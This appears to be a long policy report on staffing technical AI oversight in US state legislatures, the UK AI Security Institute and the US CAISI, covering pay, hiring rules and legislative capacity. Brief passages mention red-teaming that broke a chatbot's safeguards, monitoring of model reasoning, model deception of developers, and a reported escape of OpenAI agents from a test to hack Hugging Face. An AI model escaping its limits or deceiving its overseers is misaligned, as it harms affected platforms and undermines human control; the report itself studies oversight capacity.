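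California and New York score roughly five times as high as Virginia and seven times as high as Utah. These gaps are too large to be explained by errors in the count of session days, the index's main weakness. Ohio scores only 0.244 on pay and staff but ranks sixth overall, with 0.641, because its session appears to be 1.4 times as long as that of Congress. Squire warns that the pandemic may have inflated such counts, since several states kept their 2020 sessions open without meeting regularly.

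The index also measures how many staff a legislature has but not what they know, so a legislature could match Congress on all three components without employing anyone who had ever run a model evaluation.

### What happens when staff are scarce

The best-known research on the subject concerns the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group in which companies and state legislators write model bills together. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, estimates that states enacted 1,573 bills between 1995 and 2013 that were derived from ALEC proposals.

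*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) examines which states rely on ALEC model bills, using an internal ALEC scorecard from 1995 that listed 231 enactments. Virginia had the most, with 21, and the median state had three. The paper compares these counts with a survey of legislators from the same year, in a regression that controls for ideology and for whether members saw business or labor as a strong supporter. The regression predicts 14 ALEC laws where legislators spend the least time on policy and about two where they spend the most. An increase of one standard deviation in professionalism is associated with nearly two fewer ALEC laws.

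California (41) and New York (37) were among the five states with the most ALEC bills introduced that year, but both were near the bottom for bills enacted. Members of well-staffed legislatures evidently used the model bills too. Staff scrutiny may have stopped the bills, or the majority may have disliked them.

Hertel-Fernandez also looked at 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Those with no committee leadership posts took about 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for those with three or more posts. Committee leaders usually have more staff, which fits his argument, but they also have more experience.

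He also concludes that limited resources matter most in conservative states. The model predicts a gap of 11 laws between the least and most professional legislatures in the most conservative state, and a gap of three in the most liberal. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the regression estimates percentage effects, and the same percentage produces a bigger gap where the starting number of laws is higher. The term that tests for an extra effect in conservative states is close to zero and not statistically significant.

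A second line of research measures copying between states. Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, gathered nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. They scored each new law against every earlier one on the same policy and kept the highest score. The method, cosine similarity, treats a text as a list of word counts:

similarity = Σ(Aᵢ × Bᵢ) ÷ (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

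Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times word i appears in the first and second texts, respectively. Suppose one text contains "developer" twice and "report" once, and another contains the same words plus "audit" once. The score is 5 ÷ (√5 × √6), or 0.91, which the study would record as 91 out of 100. A 2000 Indiana law on abandoned infants scored 71 against the 1999 Texas law and shared whole passages with it.

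After accounting for which states chose to adopt each policy, the study predicts that a California law would score 20.7 points lower than one from New Hampshire, which has the least professional legislature. With a different index of professionalism, the difference is 14 points. Staff spending seemed the most likely cause, because it was the only one of the three components that remained statistically significant when the researchers tested them together. But that result was not significant in a version of the model with less demanding assumptions.

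Hansen and Jansa's follow-up study, *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures* (2020), is more encouraging for small legislatures. It found that low-resource legislatures rewrote complex policies about as much as high-resource ones did. Frontier AI bills are complex, so this finding may apply to them better than the earlier one, though rewriting a definition can also make it worse.

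Copying can cause practical problems. Missouri's governor once vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error that lawmakers had copied from an ALEC model. Jansa told Route Fifty (2022), a news site on state government, that copied laws on vaping, bullying and organ donation were about 12% less successful. He added that a state still gets most of the benefit from having the policy at all.

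None of these studies can show that hiring more staff would change the laws a state passes, because staff were not assigned to legislatures at random. The most professional legislatures are in large states that also differ from the rest in wealth, politics and much else. Hertel-Fernandez had enactment data for only one year and acknowledges that he can't say what the same legislators would have done with more resources. He also cites a rival argument by the political scientist Lynda Powell, who expects interest groups to have more influence in professional legislatures because seats there are more valuable and campaigns cost more.

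A legislature that copies another state's law is also not always weak. New York has one of the best-staffed legislatures in the country, but it amended the RAISE Act to bring it close to SB 53, and a text comparison might classify that as copying. Uniform rules make compliance easier for developers, but they also let weaknesses spread, so the quality of scrutiny in the first state matters to the others. After California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, 14 states enacted the same kind of law or a similar one in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

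### How California's staff examined SB 53

In California, committee staff known as consultants write an analysis of each bill before its hearing. For SB 53, the most technical questions went to the Assembly's privacy committee. Governor Newsom's working group on frontier models published its final report on June 17, 2025. The bill text that built on the report dates from July 8, and the hearing took place on July 16, so the consultants had at most eight days with the published text. They may have seen drafts, however, and the debate over SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had already raised many of the same issues.

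The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed several amendments, and most of their ideas reached the final law in some form.

| Subject | Bill on July 8 | Committee's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue test for a large developer | None | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting imminent danger | 15 days, as for any incident | 24 hours | 24 hours |
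| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | No explicit duty to disclose | Disclosure in frameworks and transparency reports | Disclosure in frameworks |
| Public summary of incidents | None | Yearly and anonymized | Yearly and anonymized |
| Outside audits | Developers disclose any use of third parties | Yearly from 2030 | Developers disclose any use of third parties |

The text gives some idea of the writers' training. They cite research papers, developers' system cards and the International AI Safety Report, and clearly explain why lawmakers might have to act before the evidence is complete. But they also make mistakes that a machine learning engineer would probably have caught. One passage gives the threshold for a large developer as 10^26 operations "per second", which measures a computer's speed instead of the total computation used to train a model. A supercomputer that performs a billion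 billion operations a second would need about three years to reach 10^26. The analysis states the threshold correctly elsewhere, and the error is not in the law. Another passage says that chatbots make up half of all internet activity, apparently confusing them with bots in general, which include the programs that index web pages for search engines.

A more important weakness is that the analysis quotes the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk but doesn't follow it in an earlier passage on biological weapons. Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. The passage describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Judging marginal risk requires comparing this with how far the students would have got with a search engine alone. The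 passage omits that comparison, which someone used to designing model evaluations would have asked for.

These errors did little harm because SB 53 doesn't require any particular tests. Legislators could write a workable disclosure law with help from well-read generalists. But if they wanted to set a passing score for a bioweapons evaluation, an analyst who overlooked a missing comparison could write a bad test into law.

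The definition of a critical safety incident also changed after the hearing. Under the July text, a model's deception of its developer could count even if it didn't show materially increased catastrophic risk. The later text added that condition, which spares developers from reporting trivial cases but requires state officials to make another technical judgment.

### Virginia's $25,000 study

A 2026 Virginia law directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether the state should create a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check AI models or applications against safety standards. The General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) provides $25,000 for the work, raising the commission's budget line for the year from $461,878 to $486,878.

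That would pay for about 62 hours of an outside expert's time at $400 an hour, or less than 12 weeks' salary at the hiring rate for New York's grade 27. It could cover a few meetings and a review of what other states have proposed, but not a trial in which several would-be verifiers assessed the same model and the commission compared their answers. Such a trial would be good evidence of whether the idea works.

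The commission's existing staff will presumably do most of the work, so the real cost is higher than $25,000. Studying the question first makes sense for a legislature with a short session, because members can learn between sessions and vote later. But a commission with little money for independent experts will depend on volunteers, and some of the most willing will be organizations that hope to become verifiers.

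### Where legislatures find help

**Shared research offices** are the most established remedy. Utah has few staff per member, but Williams lists four central nonpartisan agencies there, including one with 15 fiscal analysts. In Colorado's hybrid legislature, each senator can pay aides for less than one full-time job's worth of hours (1,800 a year in total, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff). Members can also use the council's research. *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (2026), for example, counts 15 bills on AI and health across the country in 2023 and 168 in 2025. Legislators can learn from such a memo what other states have tried. Judging whether a developer's test was sound would take a different kind of analyst, but one person in a central office could serve every committee.

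Many states have also set up temporary bodies to pool expertise. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states with AI committees, 18 of which have published reports. These committees can bring in academics and engineers whom the legislature could not afford to employ, but the members may have left by the time an agency asks for money to carry out the resulting law.

**Science fellowships** give legislatures temporary technical staff. The California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit that advises the state, places scientists and engineers with doctorates in legislative offices for a year. A fellow who had worked on model evaluations could have caught the problems in the SB 53 analysis in an afternoon. The drawback is turnover. Fellows learn how a bill moves and then leave, and in a state like Utah they would see only one regular session. California's legislature could also hire such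 a specialist permanently, more easily than an agency could, because its employees are outside the civil service.

Advocacy groups offer the most help, but their help is also the most open to objection. Three of them, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps draft it. The nonprofit Fathom sponsors SB 813, California's own bill on verification organizations. The privacy committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 813 also quotes Anthropic's policy proposals at length, including its plan for independent evaluators to review developers' risk reports. Anthropic knows a great deal about how such a review could work, but it would also be subject to the rules.

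Outside groups can also shape official texts beyond the legislature. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) found wording from a template by the group TeachAI in the school guidance of Utah and West Virginia. Borrowing from a template may be reasonable for classroom advice, where the group has little to gain from the exact wording. ALEC is a more concerning example because its corporate members have sometimes blocked drafts that most of its legislators supported. Companies pay ALEC $7,000 to $25,000 a year, while legislators pay $50.

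Congress has the same problem. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, and lobbyists, companies and outside groups have filled the gap, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Policy scholar Kevin Kosar told Transformer that legislators need a broker who can explain what those sources leave out.

In California, business groups opposed SB 53 while advocacy groups promoted it, and paid committee staff had both sets of arguments to consider. In 2013, Virginia delegate Patrick Hope cited a lack of staff when he explained why even progressive colleagues had introduced ALEC bills: "we don't have the staff, we don't know what we don't know". Outside help is therefore safest in legislatures with enough staff to check it, which are also the ones that need it least. Other legislatures would probably benefit more from hiring a few analysts to check what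 advocates and companies send them than from finding another group to send material.

Some legislators now use AI for help. The Economist (2026) reported an NCSL survey in which 44% of state legislative staff had used AI for work in 2025, up from 20% in 2024. Nick Hoheisel, a member of the part-time Kansas House, told the magazine that lawmakers have a heavy workload and no staff. A chatbot can explain a bill in seconds and would probably have corrected "per second" in the SB 53 analysis. But frontier developers make the leading chatbots, so a legislator who asks one about a bill to regulate those companies is again taking advice from an interested party, and may have no one to check the answer.

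## The UK AI Security Institute: paying outside the civil service scale

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) employs about 100 people who build and run model evaluations or do closely related research. Some of them used to work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Everyone except the institute's senior leaders earns £145,000 (about $195,000) a year or less. New York could pay most of these salaries under its existing grades, so pay explains only part of the institute's success in hiring. Early access to developers' models probably explains more, and a state would find such access much harder to offer.

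Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute in November 2023, and it replaced a government taskforce on frontier AI. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, try to break their safeguards, and report the results to the developers.

### A base salary and an allowance

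UK AISI pays each researcher a civil service base salary plus a technical allowance. The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like, according to the institute's *Careers* page. The pound figures below come from *Misuse Red Team*, the institute's September 2026 advert for people to attack the safeguards of frontier models. The dollar figures use the exchange rate implied by The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which converts £145,000 to about $195,000. The last column shows the New York professional grade with the closest pay range.

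| Level | Base | Allowance | Total | Total in dollars | Closest New York grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | £65,000–75,000 | $87,000–101,000 | 23 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | £85,000–95,000 | $114,000–128,000 | 27 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | £105,000–115,000 | $141,000–155,000 | 31 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | £125,000–135,000 | $168,000–182,000 | Between 31 and 37 |
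| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | $195,000 | 37 |

These posts are outside the pay framework that the British civil service uses for digital and data specialists. According to the advert, this is because they require deep expertise in AI safety and advanced AI systems.

The institute's closest equivalent to a state's technical reader works on its Model Transparency team, which studies whether evaluations and monitoring can still be trusted. The job can include reviewing developers' risk assessments and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. In its advert for the job, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, the institute expected to hire at Level 4, or possibly Level 5 for an exceptional candidate. The midpoint of Level 4 pay is about $121,000, which is 8% above New York's hiring rate for grade 27 and a little over half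 the midpoint salary for Google DeepMind's risk assessment post in the United States.

The total packages have not changed since the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* advert of 2025, but their composition has. The next table shows the top package in three adverts. The 2025 advert gives no pension rate, so the table uses the 2026 rate throughout.

| Advert | Base | Allowance | Allowance as share of salary | Employer pension contribution |
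|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | £68,770 | £76,230 | 52.6% | £19,923 |
| June 2026 | £71,525 | £73,475 | 50.7% | £20,721 |
| September 2026 | £74,605 | £70,395 | 48.5% | £21,613 |

The allowance used to make up more than half of the top package and now makes up slightly less than half. The base has risen by 8.5% and the allowance has fallen by the same number of pounds, so someone hired on the top package today is paid the same as someone hired on it in 2025, though inflation has reduced what that pay buys.

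The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary to an employee's pension and nothing on the allowance. At the top level, the contribution is £21,613, or about 15% of total salary, the same share assumed for a New York pension in the earlier comparison. If the allowance counted toward the pension, the contribution would be £42,007. Paying part of the salary as an allowance therefore saves the government about £20,400 a year for each person at that level, and the employee loses the same amount in retirement benefits.

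Without the allowance, UK AISI would struggle to compete even with other British research bodies. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, offered £96,000 to £115,000 for the post of *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*. UK AISI's highest base salary is more than £21,000 below the bottom of that range, but its highest total package is £30,000 above the top.

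The British government still pays some managers more than its best-paid evaluation researchers. The Cabinet Office offered up to £163k for an AI innovation director, who will promote and track the use of AI across departments (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*, 2026). That maximum salary is 12% higher than UK AISI's top technical package.

### Staff, budget and recruitment

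The New York Times put the AI Security Institute's headcount at roughly 100 in May 2026. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and lists separate policy, operations and strategy teams, so the total is probably higher. Recruits come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who helps lead the red team, attended Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

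The government had backed the institute with £360 million by May 2026, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. Neither figure has a stated time period, so neither gives a yearly budget. The world this wiki's *AI Security Institute (AISI)*, a machine-written digest of articles in The Economist, puts running costs at about £66 million a year, which is best treated as approximate.

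Technical salaries would account for only a small part of the £66 million, so a state that matched only UK AISI's salaries would leave out most of the institute's spending. Paying 100 people the top package would cost £16.7 million a year including pensions, about a quarter of the total. Paying them at the middle of Level 4 would cost £10.4 million, about a sixth.

Candidates for technical posts submit a CV and a short written statement, take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and have two to four interviews. The red team's process includes a research interview. The institute follows the civil service rule of appointment on merit through open competition, but it tests candidates on tasks similar to those they will do in the job. California's questionnaires, by contrast, mostly cover applicants' backgrounds. A state could add a research interview and a practical test at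 the interview stage without changing its laws, as long as someone on the panel could judge the answers.

The adverts give closing dates but not start dates, so they don't show how long hiring takes. The institute's growth is a rough guide. It started in November 2023 with people inherited from the taskforce and reached 100 technical staff by May 2026, a net gain of at most about three a month.

UK AISI also looks for people before it has a vacancy. In an August 2026 advert, *Expression of Interest*, it invited researchers whose ideas did not fit any of its current teams to get in touch, and promised to contact them if a suitable post came up. At least four of the eight listings on its job board in October were invitations of this kind, including one for a research director. A state office that kept a list of interested candidates could cut the time between a resignation and the first interview,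 though they would still have to get through the civil service process.

Security clearance limits who can do some of the work. Everyone needs a criminal record check and basic vetting, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counterterrorism check. That check and the next level, Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but a researcher who has just arrived from California may have to wait two years for some of these posts. The 2025 advert, for a team that briefs ministers and officials on where AI is heading, required Security Clearance from the start.

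The institute also takes people on consulting contracts and on secondment, where another employer lends them for a time. Benefits for both groups may differ from those of direct employees. A secondee's outside employer can sometimes keep paying them more than the government would, which would make the £145,000 limit less restrictive than it looks. The adverts don't include the number of secondees or their pay.

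### Who has left

The institute's leadership has changed repeatedly. Adam Beaumont, the former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim head, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By the end of November 2026 the institute had two directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Yarin Gal, a research director, have also left those posts.

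Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back from full-time work at the end of September for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving remains an adviser. The institute has therefore kept some access to both, which softens the loss of senior expertise at little expense.

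Departures among other staff are harder to count. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, left the civil service in 2024 after two years, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk, went to the Constellation Institute, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. A few cases are not enough to estimate turnover or how many researchers go to labs, because most job changes don't make the news.

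Some of these departures may be planned. The New York Times reports that some people call working there a government "tour of duty", which implies a limited stay. Short stays suit a research body that can replace one capable engineer with another, but they would do more damage to a state office with only two technical readers.

The move from government to a lab can also create conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected to this in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford's case shows that labs value government experience, but not how often UK AISI's researchers leave for labs.

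Conflicts of interest can also arise when someone joins government from the private sector. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs UK AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 a valuation 225 times as high, $900 billion, seemed possible. An early investor's stake would have grown by less than that because new shares dilute old ones, but Hogarth still gave up a great deal. A lab engineer who joined a state AI office might face the same choice with far less other wealth.

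### What explains the hiring

UK AISI's record supports the claim that a government can hire capable evaluation researchers for less than labs pay. The best evidence is their work. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. An organization that could attract only people the labs had rejected probably couldn't do that.

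The claim is weaker for senior people. The New York Times reports that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages but doesn't say how many, and a recent graduate at Level 3 probably had no such offer. UK AISI also has several advantages, so its success can't show how well it would do without any one of them.

The institute probably needs the allowance because its base salary is so low, but the allowance can't explain how the institute differs from New York, because the state could already pay a Level 4 researcher's salary at grade 27. An allowance would help New York with more senior researchers, because it would raise their pay without putting them in a manager's grade. California needs an allowance more, because its pay range for an IT Specialist III ends about $42,000 below UK AISI's top package. Either state could adopt an allowance if its legislature and personnel officials agreed,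 though public-sector unions might ask why only AI specialists should benefit.

London's lower pay makes the institute's offers more attractive than the dollar figures suggest. A Level 4 researcher on £95,000 earns almost as much as the minimum salary for a distinguished scientist at the Turing Institute, while the equivalent $128,000 would be less attractive in New York City. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic also recruit there, so the strongest candidates have other offers. A state can't copy London's job market, but it could recruit researchers in cheaper cities and let them work remotely. California's requirement that staff work in the office four days a week makes that difficult.

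**Early access to models** is the advantage that a university or an ordinary government office would find hardest to match. UK AISI's recruits can study systems that the public has not seen, which may be worth a considerable pay cut to someone who builds evaluations. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. The Model Transparency team also has access to the written reasoning of models from several labs. With that access, a researcher who doubted a claim like Google's 61% fall in talk of shortcuts could check the text itself.

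Neither California nor New York can promise this, because neither state's act gives officials access to unreleased models. Developers might hesitate to share these models voluntarily with a state that can fine them, and would probably sue if New York tried to require access by regulation.

Computing resources are easier to copy because a state can buy them, but the obstacle is cost. The entire budget of New York's DIGIT office is about an eighth of the £66 million that UK AISI reportedly spends each year. Some useful research costs much less than testing a frontier model. The Model Transparency team, for example, runs some of its experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download and study without a developer's permission. A state could offer that kind of research from the start.

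Letting researchers publish costs an agency almost nothing, and it matters to them because published work helps them get their next job at a university or lab. State employees could publish on evaluation methods and on developers' public frameworks, but not on the confidential quarterly summaries. UK AISI also limits what it publishes, and shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

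Departing staff stress senior political backing as the institute's advantage. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* praises its access to very senior decision makers and says that its research turns into policy unusually directly. He was also encouraging others to apply, so he had a reason to describe the institute favorably. Irving's *Why I joined AISI* says that people often asked about his move from industry because they were considering a similar one.

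Until September, Leung was both chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so the institute's findings could go directly to the prime minister. The institute has also kept its backing under three prime ministers, Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. A governor could give an AI office the same direct access at no cost, but the office would have less reach than UK AISI, which works with national intelligence agencies and other governments as well as with the developers.

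This evidence doesn't measure how much each advantage contributes, but the dollar comparison suggests that pay is unlikely to explain most of the difference between UK AISI and the two states. DIGIT has had little time to recruit, and it could already fill a grade 27 post at a salary close to what UK AISI offers. But it can't yet offer recruits a research team to join or access to a model that nobody outside the lab has tested.

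### Access without legal power

UK AISI depends on developers' cooperation. In May 2024 a parliamentary committee praised the institute's growing team but expressed "major concern" that it could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. Access has improved much since then, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) treats the early look at Mythos as a sign that developers trust the institute. Still, its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. According to The world this wiki, the leading labs also refuse to share model weights, so the institute mostly has to question a model and study its answers.

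If a developer withdrew its cooperation, UK AISI would lose a model to test and one of its best arguments for working there, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Sharing flaws privately before a release can be the fastest way to get them fixed, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the institute pressed the developer hard enough.

The institute has no power to order a fix or block a release. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the government would give it binding regulatory functions, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Pressure for stronger rules has grown since OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September, Onwurah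 asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as being in a delicate position between its work with developers and growing calls for regulation.

UK AISI's lack of legal power also limits what the states can learn from its hiring. Its staff attack models, design experiments and advise developers. A state's technical reader would assess developers' summaries, often without seeing the model, and might have to defend a judgment in court against a company's experts. People who would take a large pay cut to work at UK AISI might not take one for the state job.

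A state could narrow the difference by how it designs the job. Reviewing quarterly summaries from a handful of developers is unlikely to take a specialist all year. The office could let its technical readers spend the remaining time testing public and open-weight models and publishing the results, which would make the job more like the one that draws researchers to London. The testing would also give them recent experience of running evaluations, which they need to criticize anyone else's.

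## Federal technical bodies: special hiring powers and unstable staffing

The US counterpart to UK AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. CAISI tests some developers' models before release, and it pays technical staff more than California or New York would pay a new hire. But in 2026 it lost two directors within about three months and stopped publishing its evaluations on the administration's orders.

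### A center with three names

President Biden's administration founded the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. Over the next few weeks the Commerce Department dismissed dozens of probationary NIST employees. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center CAISI and, according to the think tank IFP, directed it toward national security risks and foreign AI. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Most documents about its staffing still call it CAISI.

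NIST as a whole has fewer positions than before. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, authorized positions in its main research account fall 8%, from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, while positions for AI work rise from 81 to 93. CAISI is only part of that AI work, and the totals don't show who left, so they could rise even if an agency replaced its most experienced evaluation researchers with a larger number of beginners.

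In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, then chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding. A department official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Burns after four days, partly because of its antipathy toward Anthropic. The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

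Burns had the background that a technical body would want in its leader, and he may have lost the job because of it. Engineers at Anthropic who are considering government work will have noticed this. If a state writes ethics rules on shares and recusals, applicants know in advance what they must give up, but they can't plan for a dispute between a government and their former employer.

The administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June, according to Transformer. Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials on June 26 about reports of the order. CAISI's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, so the order may have come after that assessment or may not have covered Chinese models. In its budget request, however, NIST asks for $5 million for research on frontier models and the publication of evaluations, and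 sets a target of eight published reports in 2027, or four without the extra money.

Control of the center has moved too. Around April, Lutnick invited White House science director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to help manage CAISI, and by October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes both facts to a report by The Information, which relied on unnamed officials. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the AP story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), worry that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think the move could bring the center more attention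 and money.

Closeness to power has probably helped UK AISI recruit, and it is not a weakness in itself. But the institute still publishes findings, so outsiders can compare what it tells ministers with what it tells the public.

### Staff and budget

NIST's budget gives staff numbers for all its AI work, not for CAISI alone, but two rough methods both give an estimate of about 30 people for CAISI. Transformer puts UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's, which implies about 30 people at CAISI if the comparison uses UK AISI's 100 or so technical staff. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, so CAISI's $10 million appropriation for 2026 would pay for about 29 people. Neither method would count guest researchers paid by another employer.

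Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets disagree. ABC News reports that UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, while Transformer reports almost six times. The difference probably comes from a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP spreads the loan over two years and adds it to CAISI's appropriation, for a total of about $15 million a year. UK AISI's reported £66 million is about $89 million, or 5.9 times that.

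Kratsios told Congress in January that CAISI could "benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). For 2027, NIST asked for $27 million for CAISI, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a later presentation, gives $28 million, apparently because it also counts an inflation adjustment of nearly $1 million. The increase would create 34 posts, 29 of them technical, including five evaluation scientists, five AI research scientists and two specialists in offensive cybersecurity.

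NIST has budgeted $143,913 for most of the technical posts and $169,279 for the senior ones. The lower figure is 29% above New York's hiring rate for grade 27 and 26% above the starting salary of a California IT Specialist III. The midpoint of Google DeepMind's range for its risk assessment post is 1.5 times the lower NIST figure, 1.3 times the higher one and 1.9 times New York's rate. At the senior level, CAISI would therefore close about half of the dollar gap in salary that a state faces.

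Salaries for all 34 people would come to $4.9 million in a full year, less than a third of the $16 million. Most of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and other running costs. NIST assumes it will spend only 75% of the salary money in the first year because new posts take time to fill. A state that funded three technical readers from January and expected all of them to be at work by February would be assuming faster hiring than NIST does, even though NIST pays better and has an established recruitment process.

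### How federal agencies get past the ordinary rules

Most federal office staff are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades. Its ceiling was $195,200 in 2025, the figure IFP uses for technical salaries, and rose 1% to $197,200 in 2026. NIST has its own pay bands under the same ceiling. Federal law gives agencies several ways to hire faster, pay more or borrow people from elsewhere.

| Tool | Legal limit | 2026 salary ceiling | Evidence of use |
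|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-hire authority | Requires a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need; a special authority for AI jobs runs through 2028 | $197,200 | Agencies hired more than 250 AI specialists by October 2024, through this and other routes |
| Special pay rates | For jobs where agencies have serious trouble hiring or keeping staff | $197,200 | The Department of Veterans Affairs raised pay for about 7,000 IT staff by an average of 17% in 2023 |
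| Senior scientific and technical posts | For work above the top General Schedule grade | $228,000, or $209,600 if the agency lacks a certified appraisal system | CAISI's use unknown |
| Critical pay | 800 posts across the government; each needs central approval | $253,100, or more with the president's written approval | Agencies have filled only a small fraction of the 800 |
| Term-limited expert posts | Up to four years under the most common authority | Usually $197,200 | Tech Force, a recruitment scheme for two-year posts |
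| Exchanges with universities and nonprofits | Two years, with a possible extension of two more | No fixed ceiling if the person stays on the home employer's payroll | The National Science Foundation has long relied on visiting academics |

**Direct hire** lets an agency skip the usual ranking of candidates, though it must still advertise the post and check qualifications. It speeds up hiring but doesn't change pay. New York already has a similar program, NY HELPS, so the state would gain less from copying direct hire than from copying the other federal hiring powers.

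Special pay rates help agencies keep mid-level programmers but are of little use for senior researchers, because they are capped at the same level as ordinary salaries. California's power to hire above the minimum is capped in a similar way. Neither state has an obvious equivalent of critical pay, which was designed for a handful of people with rare expertise. Even critical pay stops below $295,000, the bottom of the range for OpenAI's misalignment post, unless the president approves more.

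IFP argues that CAISI's senior researchers and team leaders will need higher pay than the General Schedule allows, and recommends senior scientific posts or appointments outside the competitive civil service. The senior scientific posts would raise the pay ceiling by about $31,000. That would help CAISI compete for staff with universities and nonprofits, but much less with frontier developers.

**Exchanges** allow the most flexibility on pay. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a professor can work at a federal agency while remaining a university employee, and the two employers agree on how to split the cost. Some nonprofits also qualify, but companies do not, so CAISI could not use the act to borrow an engineer from OpenAI. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to apply for federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements or collaborations through nonprofits.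 IFP lists exchanges and loans of staff from other agencies among possible stopgaps, but calls them piecemeal and says they would not be enough even for a small version of CAISI. Exchanges are also temporary, so borrowed professors are due back at their universities just as they become familiar with the work.

### Tech Force and the people it replaces

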